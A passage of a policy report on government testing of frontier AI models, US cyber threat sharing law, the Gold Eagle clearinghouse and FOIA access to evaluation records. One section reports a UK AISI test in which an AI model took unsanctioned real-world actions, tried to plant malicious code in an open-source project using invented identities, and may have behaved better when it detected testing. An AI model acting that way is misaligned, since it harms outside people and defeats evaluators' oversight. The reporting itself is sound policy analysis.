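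The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. AISI had already published findings on Mythos, which showed that this concern did not require stopping all public reports. Gizmodo also described a dispute within the administration, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The pause may therefore have had as much to do with who controlled testing as with what was safe to publish.

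The pause continued after at least part of its stated purpose had been met. The White House finished the framework in August, but ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre was still not publishing its research. The centre also had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

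In May 2026 NIST said that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on models that were still unreleased. Accounts of CAISI's record often cite this figure, which counts completed evaluations whether or not the results were published. It may also include assessments after release and other research, since NIST mentioned both in the preceding sentence. NIST gave no breakdown by developer or date, so the figure is evidence of CAISI's activity but provides little information about its findings.

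One of CAISI's conclusions did become public, but it was about a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no such agreement. CAISI found that the model underperformed on accuracy, security and cost, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight models, so CAISI needed no permission and had no confidential access to protect. The case is therefore weak evidence that CAISI criticizes outsiders publicly while staying discreet about its partners. It would be stronger evidence if CAISI had also published its results for similar American models.

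### Does dependence make testers lenient?

A government agency that will need access to a developer's next model may soften its criticism of the current one, even if nobody threatens to withhold access. Outsiders could detect this only by comparing the agency's published findings with those it kept private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written by researchers from many universities and institutes, concluded that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. A lenient government test could make that problem worse by officially endorsing a weak claim.

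The best evidence comes from AISI's dealings with Anthropic in the second half of 2026. AISI had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, deliberately giving them internet access and testing them without their usual cyber safeguards. On 4 August it published a report on what went wrong. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case the model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge, who refused to accept it. Investigators found no real-world harm.

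AISI named the developers, attributing 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Nolan reported. This suggests that AISI does not hide bad news to protect its access, but the evidence is limited. The models had contacted people outside the test, so AISI could hardly have counted on keeping the incident secret. It also had to explain its own conduct, because it had left the internet connection on. A damaging finding known only to AISI and the developer would be a better test of its independence.

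About five weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The timing suggests that Anthropic was punishing AISI for the August report, but there is no other evidence for that. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) noted that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The same had been true of Mythos 5 after a US government review, and AISI had still been able to test it, so the restriction does not fully explain the change.

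Pressure from Washington is another possible explanation. Before Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September, the White House reportedly asked them not to give AISI access until US authorities had tested them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official called it "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, this policy may also have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Neither company replied to Kelly's request for confirmation.

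Losing access did not make AISI noticeably more deferential. On 23 October it published a further report on the Mythos 5 incident alongside Anthropic's own assessment. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved them or because they had detected that they were being tested. The second explanation is much less flattering to a developer, and the public heard both. Anthropic deserves some credit for investigating its own model in public and publishing at the same time as its critic.

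CAISI's record doesn't clearly show whether access makes it lenient toward developers, because the reported order to stop publishing came from the White House. OpenAI, at least, was asking for a stronger CAISI at the time. Its paper *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposed that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with CAISI doing much of the work. The proposal was partly self-interested, because OpenAI also wanted a single national system in place of separate state rules. But it means that a large developer had something to lose if federal testing collapsed, which gives CAISI some bargaining power.

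Developers also have reasons to stay on good terms with the US government that have nothing to do with testing. Anthropic had refused to make its models available for "all lawful purposes", and Caleb Withers of CNAS, commenting on the White House order, pointed out that the company's dispute with the Pentagon had led to its designation as a supply-chain risk. Companies that see such measures may be more reluctant to refuse a voluntary test. This gives the government more leverage, but it does little for accountability if officials apply the pressure informally and under rules that nobody else can read.

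Private evaluators face the same problem more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies select, though "entirely" is too strong given what AISI has published. Developers do not choose AISI's staff or set its budget, so they have less influence over it than over a contractor, but they still control its access to unreleased models.

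AISI has less leverage than its American counterparts because the leading developers it tests are American. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that when AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, British officials feared that only Washington would review frontier models. The Trump administration then dropped its request that developers keep new models from AISI, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited an 11 October report in The Telegraph. Developers may again share unreleased models with Britain, but they do not have to, and Washington could renew its request before any future release.

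## What protections come with sharing cyber threat data?

Most of the terms on which governments test AI models are confidential, but the main US rules for sharing cyber threat data are in a public law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Before Congress passed it, the federal government did not know the extent of the cyber threats it faced and lacked information that companies held, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Act encourages companies to volunteer that information by protecting them from some of the legal consequences of sharing it. These protections also partly limit the ability of courts, regulators and the public to question what companies and agencies do with the information.

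### What companies can share

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2018) defines the two kinds of information the Act covers. A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat or weakness, such as a software flaw, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an attack caused. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the examples of a software publisher reporting a flaw in its own product and a researcher describing a way into an industrial control system. A defensive measure is a tool or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat without breaking into or seriously damaging someone else's system.

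The Act does not mention AI. A flaw that Anthropic's Mythos finds in a web browser clearly counts as an indicator. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, is harder to classify. Under the Act, a security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. So a jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files probably qualifies, but one that extracts instructions for making anthrax probably does not. Test results about biological risk seem to fall outside the Act for the same reason.

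The Act may also not cover distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. It excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service, and a distiller may have done nothing else. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, thinks the present definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he told Roll Call that the law would "absolutely" benefit from new definitions for things like distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

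### What each protection costs

Congress created the protections because legal risk discouraged companies from sharing what they knew. The table shows how that reason applies to each protection and which forum the protection disadvantages.

| Protection | Why a company might otherwise stay quiet | Forum it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from federal and state public-records laws | Rivals or attackers could request its report | The public and the press |
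| Immunity from lawsuits over monitoring, sharing and receiving | Customers could sue it for passing on their data | Courts |
| Antitrust exemption for exchanging threat data | Cooperation between rivals could look like collusion | Courts and competition authorities |
| Ban on using shared data to regulate lawful activity | It would be giving its regulator evidence against itself | Regulators |
| Exemption from rules on private contact with officials who are deciding a case | A quick warning could disrupt a formal proceeding | Other parties to the proceeding |

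The immunity covers only sharing or receiving a warning, so it does not excuse a company for writing careless software. But the U.S. Code explicitly states that the Act creates no duty to share a warning or act on one. If a hospital ignores a warning about its network, patients would need some other law to hold it responsible.

To receive immunity, a company that reports to the federal government also generally has to use the intake process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The exceptions are follow-up conversations about an earlier report and communications with the company's own regulator. DHS and the Department of Justice note in their guidance that the Act's permission to share can apply even where its immunity does not. A developer that tells the wrong office about a flaw may therefore be acting lawfully but still have to defend itself in court.

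The antitrust exemption does not cover exchanges about prices, customers or future competitive plans. Two developers could warn each other about an attack, but the exemption would not protect an agreement to delay their next models. Regulators may use shared data to inform new cybersecurity rules, and they can still obtain the same facts through their own powers. The Act does not change any duty to report under another law.

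In return for these protections, the Act requires some oversight. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, must report jointly to Congress every two years on whether agencies used the data appropriately, passed it on in time, classified it properly and protected people's privacy. The government must publish the unclassified parts of these reports. The Act also preserves whistleblower protections. The testing agreements between CAISI and developers have no published equivalent of this oversight, so Congress can see more clearly how agencies handle a reported software flaw than how they handle a failed safety test.

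### Is the Act still in force?

The Act was in force on 5 December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) records that it remained expired until 12 November, when Congress renewed it to 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for several days. On 3 February the president signed a renewal that ran to 30 September and applied retroactively to the day the original term ended, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. On 2 September the president signed a stopgap funding law that extended the Act to 11 December.

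During a lapse, companies remain protected for information they have already shared but not for anything they share while it lasts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained during the first lapse. The renewal later restored that protection retroactively, but a company deciding in October 2025 whether to report a flaw could not have counted on this.

Few people in Congress oppose a long renewal of the Act. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants the renewal to limit officials' ability to press social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is largely about the past conduct of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security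 Agency, which has the same initials as the Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the two.

Thirty-five business groups wrote to congressional leaders in November that AI can find and exploit flaws "at machine speed", which leaves defenders less time to consult lawyers before sharing. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, shares Paul's concern about government overreach. But he argued in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) that opening voluntarily shared threat data to records requests would be "solving the wrong problem".

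### The older law on critical infrastructure

Congress had made a similar bargain in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks. After the September 2001 attacks, the government wanted to know where that infrastructure was vulnerable, but companies feared that the public or plaintiffs' lawyers would obtain whatever they handed over.

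The 2002 law protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that is not normally public, if a company voluntarily gives it to DHS and asks for protection. This category is broader than cyber threat indicators and could include a complete assessment of a power company's weaknesses. Public-records laws do not apply to the submission. If the company submitted it in good faith, officials and private plaintiffs may not use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent. Like the 2015 Act, these rules limit the public and the courts, though both can still seek the same facts elsewhere. An official who knowingly leaks the information can go to prison for up to a year.

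The older law is better for legislators in one respect, because it expressly allows officials to give the information to Congress and to the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor. The 2015 Act lists the purposes for which federal officials may disclose an indicator, and congressional oversight is not one of them. A committee could still ask for an indicator, but an agency could argue that the Act does not allow it to comply.

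The 2002 law also has no expiry date, so if the 2015 Act lapsed again, a developer could still get protection for reporting a weakness in a water company's control system. But it would lose the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption and immunity for sharing user data.

### How much sharing has the Act produced?

Much of the official evidence concerns Automated Indicator Sharing, a DHS system that sends cyber threat indicators directly between participants' computers. The department's inspector general reported in September 2024 that participation had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93%. One reason was that a federal agency had stopped contributing.

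Even before this decline, the inspector general's office (DHS OIG) had found limited progress in 2019 and 2020 on the quality of the information, according to HSToday. In its review of 2023 and 2024, the office recommended only that the cybersecurity agency decide whether to keep the system running after September 2025. The agency would probably have decided already if it were confident that companies valued the service.

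These figures do not show that the Act failed. An indicator can be anything from one suspicious internet address to a flaw affecting every bank in the country, so the count is a poor measure of usefulness. The Congressional Research Service adds that government agencies supply most of the system's indicators. Companies can share through industry groups instead and still receive the Act's protections, but the system's totals do not include those exchanges.

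The lapses are a rough test of whether the legal protections matter. Daniel, whose group's members exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said that some organisations stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned. Both accounts could be true, since established networks had contracts and habits to rely on. The lapses were also short, and companies had reason to expect a renewal, so a permanent expiry could do more damage.

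### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse of the kind Executive Order 14409 had called for six weeks earlier. It uses frontier AI to pool reports of software flaws found by government and industry, rank the most serious and coordinate the fixes. The participants include the White House, the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency and the Pentagon, along with open-source software groups and critical-infrastructure companies. *Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government did not name the companies and gave few details at the launch about how the system works.

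The White House promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought such promises were overblown, but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first. AI has made flaws easier to find, but someone still has to write, test and install each patch, on systems that may run a hospital. The government also appears to be doing less of the routine work behind the faster coordination it promises. Daniel has noticed fewer alerts from the cybersecurity agency and says that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the flaws it catalogues. He attributes both changes to smaller budgets and staffs.

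The choice of which flaws to patch first deserves some scrutiny. If Gold Eagle ranks a flaw in a small town's water system below one in a bank's software, the town bears the risk of waiting, and it can't object if it doesn't know the flaw exists. The government could publish its general criteria for ranking flaws without identifying any that are unpatched.

The procedure for receiving reports affects companies' legal position as well as public oversight. Congress made DHS the main channel for threat data. Under the U.S. Code, the president can designate another agency to run an additional channel only after explaining the need to Congress, and cannot choose the Defense Department or the NSA. Developers keep their immunity if Gold Eagle receives their reports through the existing DHS process, but they may lose it if they send reports straight to the Pentagon or the Treasury.

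The Act does not let an agency require a company to share threat data, or make sharing a condition of access to the government's data or a federal contract. This protects smaller companies from pressure, but it also means that Gold Eagle cannot use the Act to make a developer report a flaw it would rather not disclose.

### Sharing between developers

Developers also exchange warnings without involving the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

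Warning other AI developers directly can be faster than going through an agency. If someone finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, a direct warning lets all of them respond before it spreads. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption helps when the warning is about a cyberattack, but the Act may not cover a warning about a technique for getting biological weapons advice.

The public has even less access to these exchanges than to those with government. Government agencies may not have copies, so there may be no public record to request, and the inspectors general review only what the government does. Developers outside the forum may not receive the warning either. Under the Act, sharing an indicator with one company does not entitle other companies to it, and recipients must respect any lawful limits the sender sets. A small developer could release a model with a weakness that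 its larger rivals had known about for months.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose a developer's unreleased model finds a serious flaw in an open-source program that runs on millions of servers. At first only the developer knows. The Act does not require the developer to tell anyone, but the developer would normally alert the program's maintainers, because they can write a patch for everyone.

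The developer then reports the flaw through the DHS process. In the automated version, the report goes to seven federal agencies: the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The system can hold the report back only under controls that all seven agency heads have approved. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it could learn of the flaw well before a patch exists.

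Several parties can delay the fix at this point. The developer may hold back details while it checks whether the flaw is real, the maintainers may be a few volunteers with other jobs, and Gold Eagle's staff may put more urgent flaws first. These delays can all be reasonable, but the users whose servers are at risk would not know about them.

An intelligence agency may want a delay because an unpatched flaw can give it a way into an adversary's computers. The Act allows federal agencies to use shared indicators only for listed purposes, mainly protecting systems and stopping certain serious crimes, and spying is not among them. However, the Act leaves "authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities" unaffected, which gives government lawyers some room to argue otherwise. An agency that had already found the flaw itself could also say it was relying on its own discovery.

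The government has a procedure for this conflict, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a 2017 White House charter, a board from about ten departments and agencies decides whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw so that someone can fix it, or to keep it secret for intelligence, military or police work. The NSA provides the board's secretariat. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

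The charter allows an exception for flaws shared under a nondisclosure agreement with a company or a foreign government, since the agreement may restrict what officials can do with them. The agency that holds such a flaw records it internally and reports it to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many such flaws there are. The detailed rules are in a classified annex. A flaw that officials learn about while testing a model under Executive Order 14409's nondisclosure terms could fall under this exception. A developer could reduce that risk by stating in its agreement that the government may always pass a flaw to whoever can fix it.

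Some information about the process is public. According to a summary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had kept secret in earlier years. The summary did not include the number of flaws the government was still withholding, so outsiders could not work out how often the board chose to keep a flaw secret.

Once a patch is available, different people could learn different parts of the history.

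| Who | What they could find out |
|---|---|
| Users and journalists | What the flaw was, from the maintainers' public notice, but not the developer's report to the government |
| A court | Whether a company failed to protect its customers, but not whether the developer was wrong to share the data under the Act |
| A regulator | The dates and facts it can demand under its own powers |
| Inspectors general | When agencies received the report, who saw it and whether they used it properly |
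| Congress | The inspectors' findings, including any classified annex |

The inspectors general are best placed to discover an unjustified delay by the government. But their joint reports cover two years of activity across seven departments, so the inspectors may never examine this flaw. They also can't tell users how long the developer knew about it before reporting it.

### Users whose data is in the report

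Reports about attackers often contain personal data, though reports about software flaws can contain none. When a developer catches someone using its model to plan a hack, the evidence may include the person's account details and private conversations with the chatbot. Those conversations may name victims, colleagues or people unconnected to the attack.

Before sharing threat data, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The U.S. Code lets it review the material or use an automated filter. A suspected attacker's email address, for example, can stay if it is directly related to the threat. If the filter misses a bystander's name and the company doesn't know, the company has not necessarily broken the rule.

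Officials can use the shared data for purposes beyond cybersecurity, including responding to threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting fraud, identity theft, espionage and trade secret theft. A user whom a developer reports for suspected hacking could therefore face prosecution for something else in the same conversation.

That user may never learn about the report. Federal procedures must include a way to notify US persons when an agency has shared their personal information in violation of the Act, but the procedures need not cover lawful sharing or people who are not US persons. A security researcher whom the developer mistook for a criminal would have no right under the Act to see or correct the report, and the developer's immunity would probably block a lawsuit over the sharing.

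Recent inspector general reviews found no personal data shared in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is good evidence that the existing system works as designed. But it relies heavily on standard technical fields, such as internet addresses and file signatures, which reveal much less about a person than months of chatbot conversations. The same safeguards could work less well on free text like those conversations.

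Users whom a developer suspects of seeking biological weapons have even less protection. Their conversations are probably not cyber threat indicators, so a developer that reports them would not have the Act's immunity and would have to rely on its own privacy policy and other laws. The Act's requirements for removing irrelevant personal data and for inspector general reviews would not apply either.

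## Can the US Freedom of Information Act reach these records?

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must then persuade a judge that the exemption fits. Agencies must also publish their rules and post some other documents online without waiting for a request (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The Act does not bind private companies, so a journalist who wants Anthropic's or OpenAI's test results can use the Act only if a federal agency has them.

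### What counts as an agency record?

Some people who shape AI policy are outside the Act because it covers the more independent offices around the president but not the president's personal staff, such as the chief of staff. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy both handle requests as agencies. In March 2026 ONCD proposed its first rules for handling requests, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*, in which it promised "the fullest possible disclosure of records". CAISI's own copy of a written report to the White House is an agency record, but an in-person briefing leaves nothing to request if CAISI's staff keep no notes.

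In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the government's right to obtain a document does not make it an agency record. Private researchers had spent about $15 million in federal grants on a study of diabetes treatments, and doctors who doubted its findings asked the government for the raw data. Officials had the right to inspect the data and take permanent custody of it, but they had never taken it. Congress later opened some grant-funded research data to requests, but that change does not cover a developer that volunteers its model for testing, because the developer has no grant.

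In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court set the test that courts still use to decide what counts as an agency record. The agency must have created or obtained the document, and must control it at the time of the request, meaning that the agency acquired it in the course of official work. A publisher of tax news had requested copies of court decisions that the department received in its tax cases. The Court held that these were agency records, even though judges had written them and the publisher could have got them from the courts.

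Control can be hard to establish when an outsider supplied the document. The federal courts in Washington ask whether the supplier meant to keep control, whether the agency can use and dispose of the document as it likes, whether staff have read or relied on it, and whether it is in the agency's files. A promise of secrecy does not by itself take a document outside the Act. But a testing agreement that required CAISI to return or delete a developer's files would help the government argue that the developer still controlled them. In 2013 a federal judge accepted a similar argument, ruling that the NSA's copy of a presidential directive on cybersecurity was not an agency record because the White House had kept control of it.

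Under these tests, whether the Act reaches records of a model evaluation can depend on where they are created and kept. Suppose officials log in to a developer's computers, run their tests there and read the results on screen. Under *Forsham*, the results on the developer's servers are probably not agency records, even if the officials could have demanded copies. Anything the officials download, or write to a colleague afterwards, is probably an agency record. A report they draft on the developer's system is a harder case, because the agency created it but may not control it. Since 2007 the Act has covered records that a contractor keeps for an agency, but that rule fits a company paid to store government files much better than a developer that hosts a voluntary test.

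There may be good security reasons for viewing results this way, since each extra copy of a dangerous finding could be stolen. The Act also does not require officials to write anything down. Other federal laws require agencies to document their decisions, but members of the public can seldom enforce those laws.

The White House seems to have left companies with little in writing about its testing framework. It shared a draft and companies sent back edits, but those involved were later "essentially relying on memory", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Any company edits that an agency kept are agency records.

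CAISI's evaluations are more clearly agency records. In June, US Senator Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings (Budd, 2026). An unpublished evaluation in CAISI's files is still an agency record, so anyone can request it, and the dispute would be about whether an exemption allows CAISI to withhold it.

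### The grounds for refusal

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national security. An official with the authority to classify must have decided that disclosure would cause damage they can identify, and the information must concern a subject listed in an executive order. Judges may read the document in private, but they usually defer to officials' predictions of harm.

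Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. A statute passed since 2009 must cite the exemption to qualify, as the 2015 cybersecurity Act does for threat data that companies share with the government. Many of these statutes are narrow. For example, the Department of Justice's list of statutes that courts have accepted includes one protecting data that would identify individual pesticide producers. A much broader 1959 statute protects information about the NSA's activities, whether or not it is classified. Because the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, records explaining those decisions may be among the hardest to obtain.

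These records could become even harder to obtain. In June 2026 the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, proposed a FOIA exemption for "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that officials consider sensitive but have not classified. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition urging Congress to reject it.

Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that an agency would not have to hand over in a lawsuit. These include officials' discussions before a decision, confidential legal advice, and communications with the president or close presidential advisers. Discussions are protected so that officials feel free to propose ideas that may be bad and to criticise one another's, but this protection generally does not cover the decision they reach.

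Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release any part of the document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. Since 2016, it may withhold the exempt part only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. In 2021, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that an agency claiming Exemption 5 must explain concretely how releasing the specific material would cause that harm. This foreseeable-harm rule does not apply to Exemption 3, so agencies have a reason to cite a secrecy statute whenever one arguably fits.

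### When is a company's information confidential?

Most of what developers give the government would fall under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and other confidential commercial information obtained from outside government. In the D.C. Circuit, a trade secret must relate directly to how a company makes its product. This excludes customer lists and prices, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. A developer's training method could therefore qualify as a trade secret, but its list of early users could be exempt only as confidential commercial information.

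Courts have changed how they define "confidential". From 1974, the D.C. Circuit asked whether disclosure would probably either make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position. The test required evidence of harm, and agencies sometimes lost.

The court loosened the test for volunteered information in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). An industry body had voluntarily given the commission reports on safety problems at nuclear plants, on condition that the commission not release them without the body's consent. The court ruled that information a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not customarily make it public. It kept the stricter test for information that companies have to provide.

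The advocacy group that wanted the reports warned that regulators and companies could abuse this distinction. A regulator could let companies volunteer information that it had the power to demand, and then keep that information secret. The majority replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented, objecting that judges would no longer check whether a company's habit of secrecy was reasonable.

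Under *Critical Mass*, voluntary AI testing is close to ideal for a developer that wants secrecy, because the developer chooses to hand over information that it normally keeps private. The public would have had a stronger claim to the same information if a law had required the developer to submit it, at least until the Supreme Court changed the rule for both voluntary and required submissions in 2019.

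That case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in food stamps. The Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm because it found no such requirement in the Act's wording. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Three justices would have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

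The Court did not decide whether an assurance of confidentiality is necessary, because the shops had one. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has since argued in a case against the Labor Department that Exemption 4 does not apply without an assurance. Agencies often prefer a looser reading, in which the circumstances can imply one. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold documents that Boeing had submitted to get its 737 MAX flying again after two crashes. An airline passengers' group argued that the agency had publicly promised transparency, but the court thought those promises were too general to cancel the assurances Boeing had received. Because Boeing had those assurances, the case also left open whether they are necessary.

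Whether an assurance of confidentiality is necessary may not matter much for pre-release testing, because Executive Order 14409 offers developers nondisclosure terms that would probably count as one. It matters more when a developer reports something outside any agreement. When Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications its model had submitted, the department may not have promised confidentiality. If an assurance is necessary, the department would have to infer one from the circumstances.

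Exemption 4 covers only information from outside government, so an agency cannot easily use it to withhold its own testers' conclusions, although it can remove passages that would reveal what the developer supplied. The foreseeable-harm rule has also partly restored the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* removed. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that an agency using the exemption must foresee that disclosure would harm the company's commercial or financial interests. An agency could probably meet that test for an unreleased safeguard, but would have more trouble with a flaw the developer fixed a year ago.

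### Protect Democracy's request

The first major test of the Act in this field concerns the government's unpublished testing framework. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests to ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), Protect Democracy asked for the framework's full text, the legal authority for it and information on the companies involved. It also asked about the terms, participants and legal authority of Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

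ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". It had a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, though it had received only 13 new ones (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). Delays are common across the government. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year and had their largest backlog ever. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even a simple request, by which time a developer may have released another model.

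Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court for an urgent order. The proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the four bodies to finish searching by 15 September and, by the end of the month, to release the records or provide a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and the reason for withholding it.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that the records would be much less useful later. Congress was deciding whether to renew the 2015 cybersecurity Act, and a senior official had said Gold Eagle depended on that Act. California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and new models were already going through the secret review.

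The Office of Science and Technology Policy sent Protect Democracy 132 almost entirely redacted pages in September. Marcus learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, any Gold Eagle terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information described a September agreement between the two sides.

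On 30 October ONCD answered for all four defendants. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the Vaughn index in detail.

| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
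| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 27 emails and a Commerce Department letter naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

ONCD gave several reasons for withholding the records, including that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It relied on the 2015 cybersecurity Act for Exemption 3. It said the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists, which companies had submitted to it for national security purposes. For Exemption 5 it cited presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. It also said it could not reasonably separate anything for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims when it published its account on 6 November.

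The index lists no Gold Eagle terms. The agencies may have found none because companies joined without written terms, or because another body, such as the Department of Homeland Security, holds the terms.

### The framework

The claim that the framework is classified is potentially the strongest, because judges defer to officials on national security, but earlier events make it harder to defend. The executive order classified the benchmark and the threshold, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that it did not classify the framework. Protect Democracy's memorandum quotes an unnamed White House official as saying in August that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went through the framework with leading developers, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

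The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document later. The 2009 executive order on classification allows an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official takes part personally or directs it. Showing the framework to a few companies would probably not force the government to show it to everyone. But if officials showed it to anyone without a security clearance, a judge could reasonably ask why they had shared a secret whose release would do grave damage.

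The phrase in ONCD's letter also doesn't match the 2009 order's standard for either "Secret" information, whose disclosure could cause "serious damage", or "Top Secret" information, whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The mismatch could just be careless drafting, and a sworn statement from the official who classified the document could explain it.

Exemption 3 looks like a much weaker basis for withholding. The 2015 cybersecurity Act covers only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures shared with the federal government. A rule that officials have 30 days to review a model describes neither a threat nor a weakness, so it is not an indicator. The government has a better argument that such rules are defensive measures, because a defensive measure can be a "procedure". But the procedure has to be applied to a computer system or the information on it to counter a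 known or suspected threat, and a procedure for deciding who reviews a model is not.

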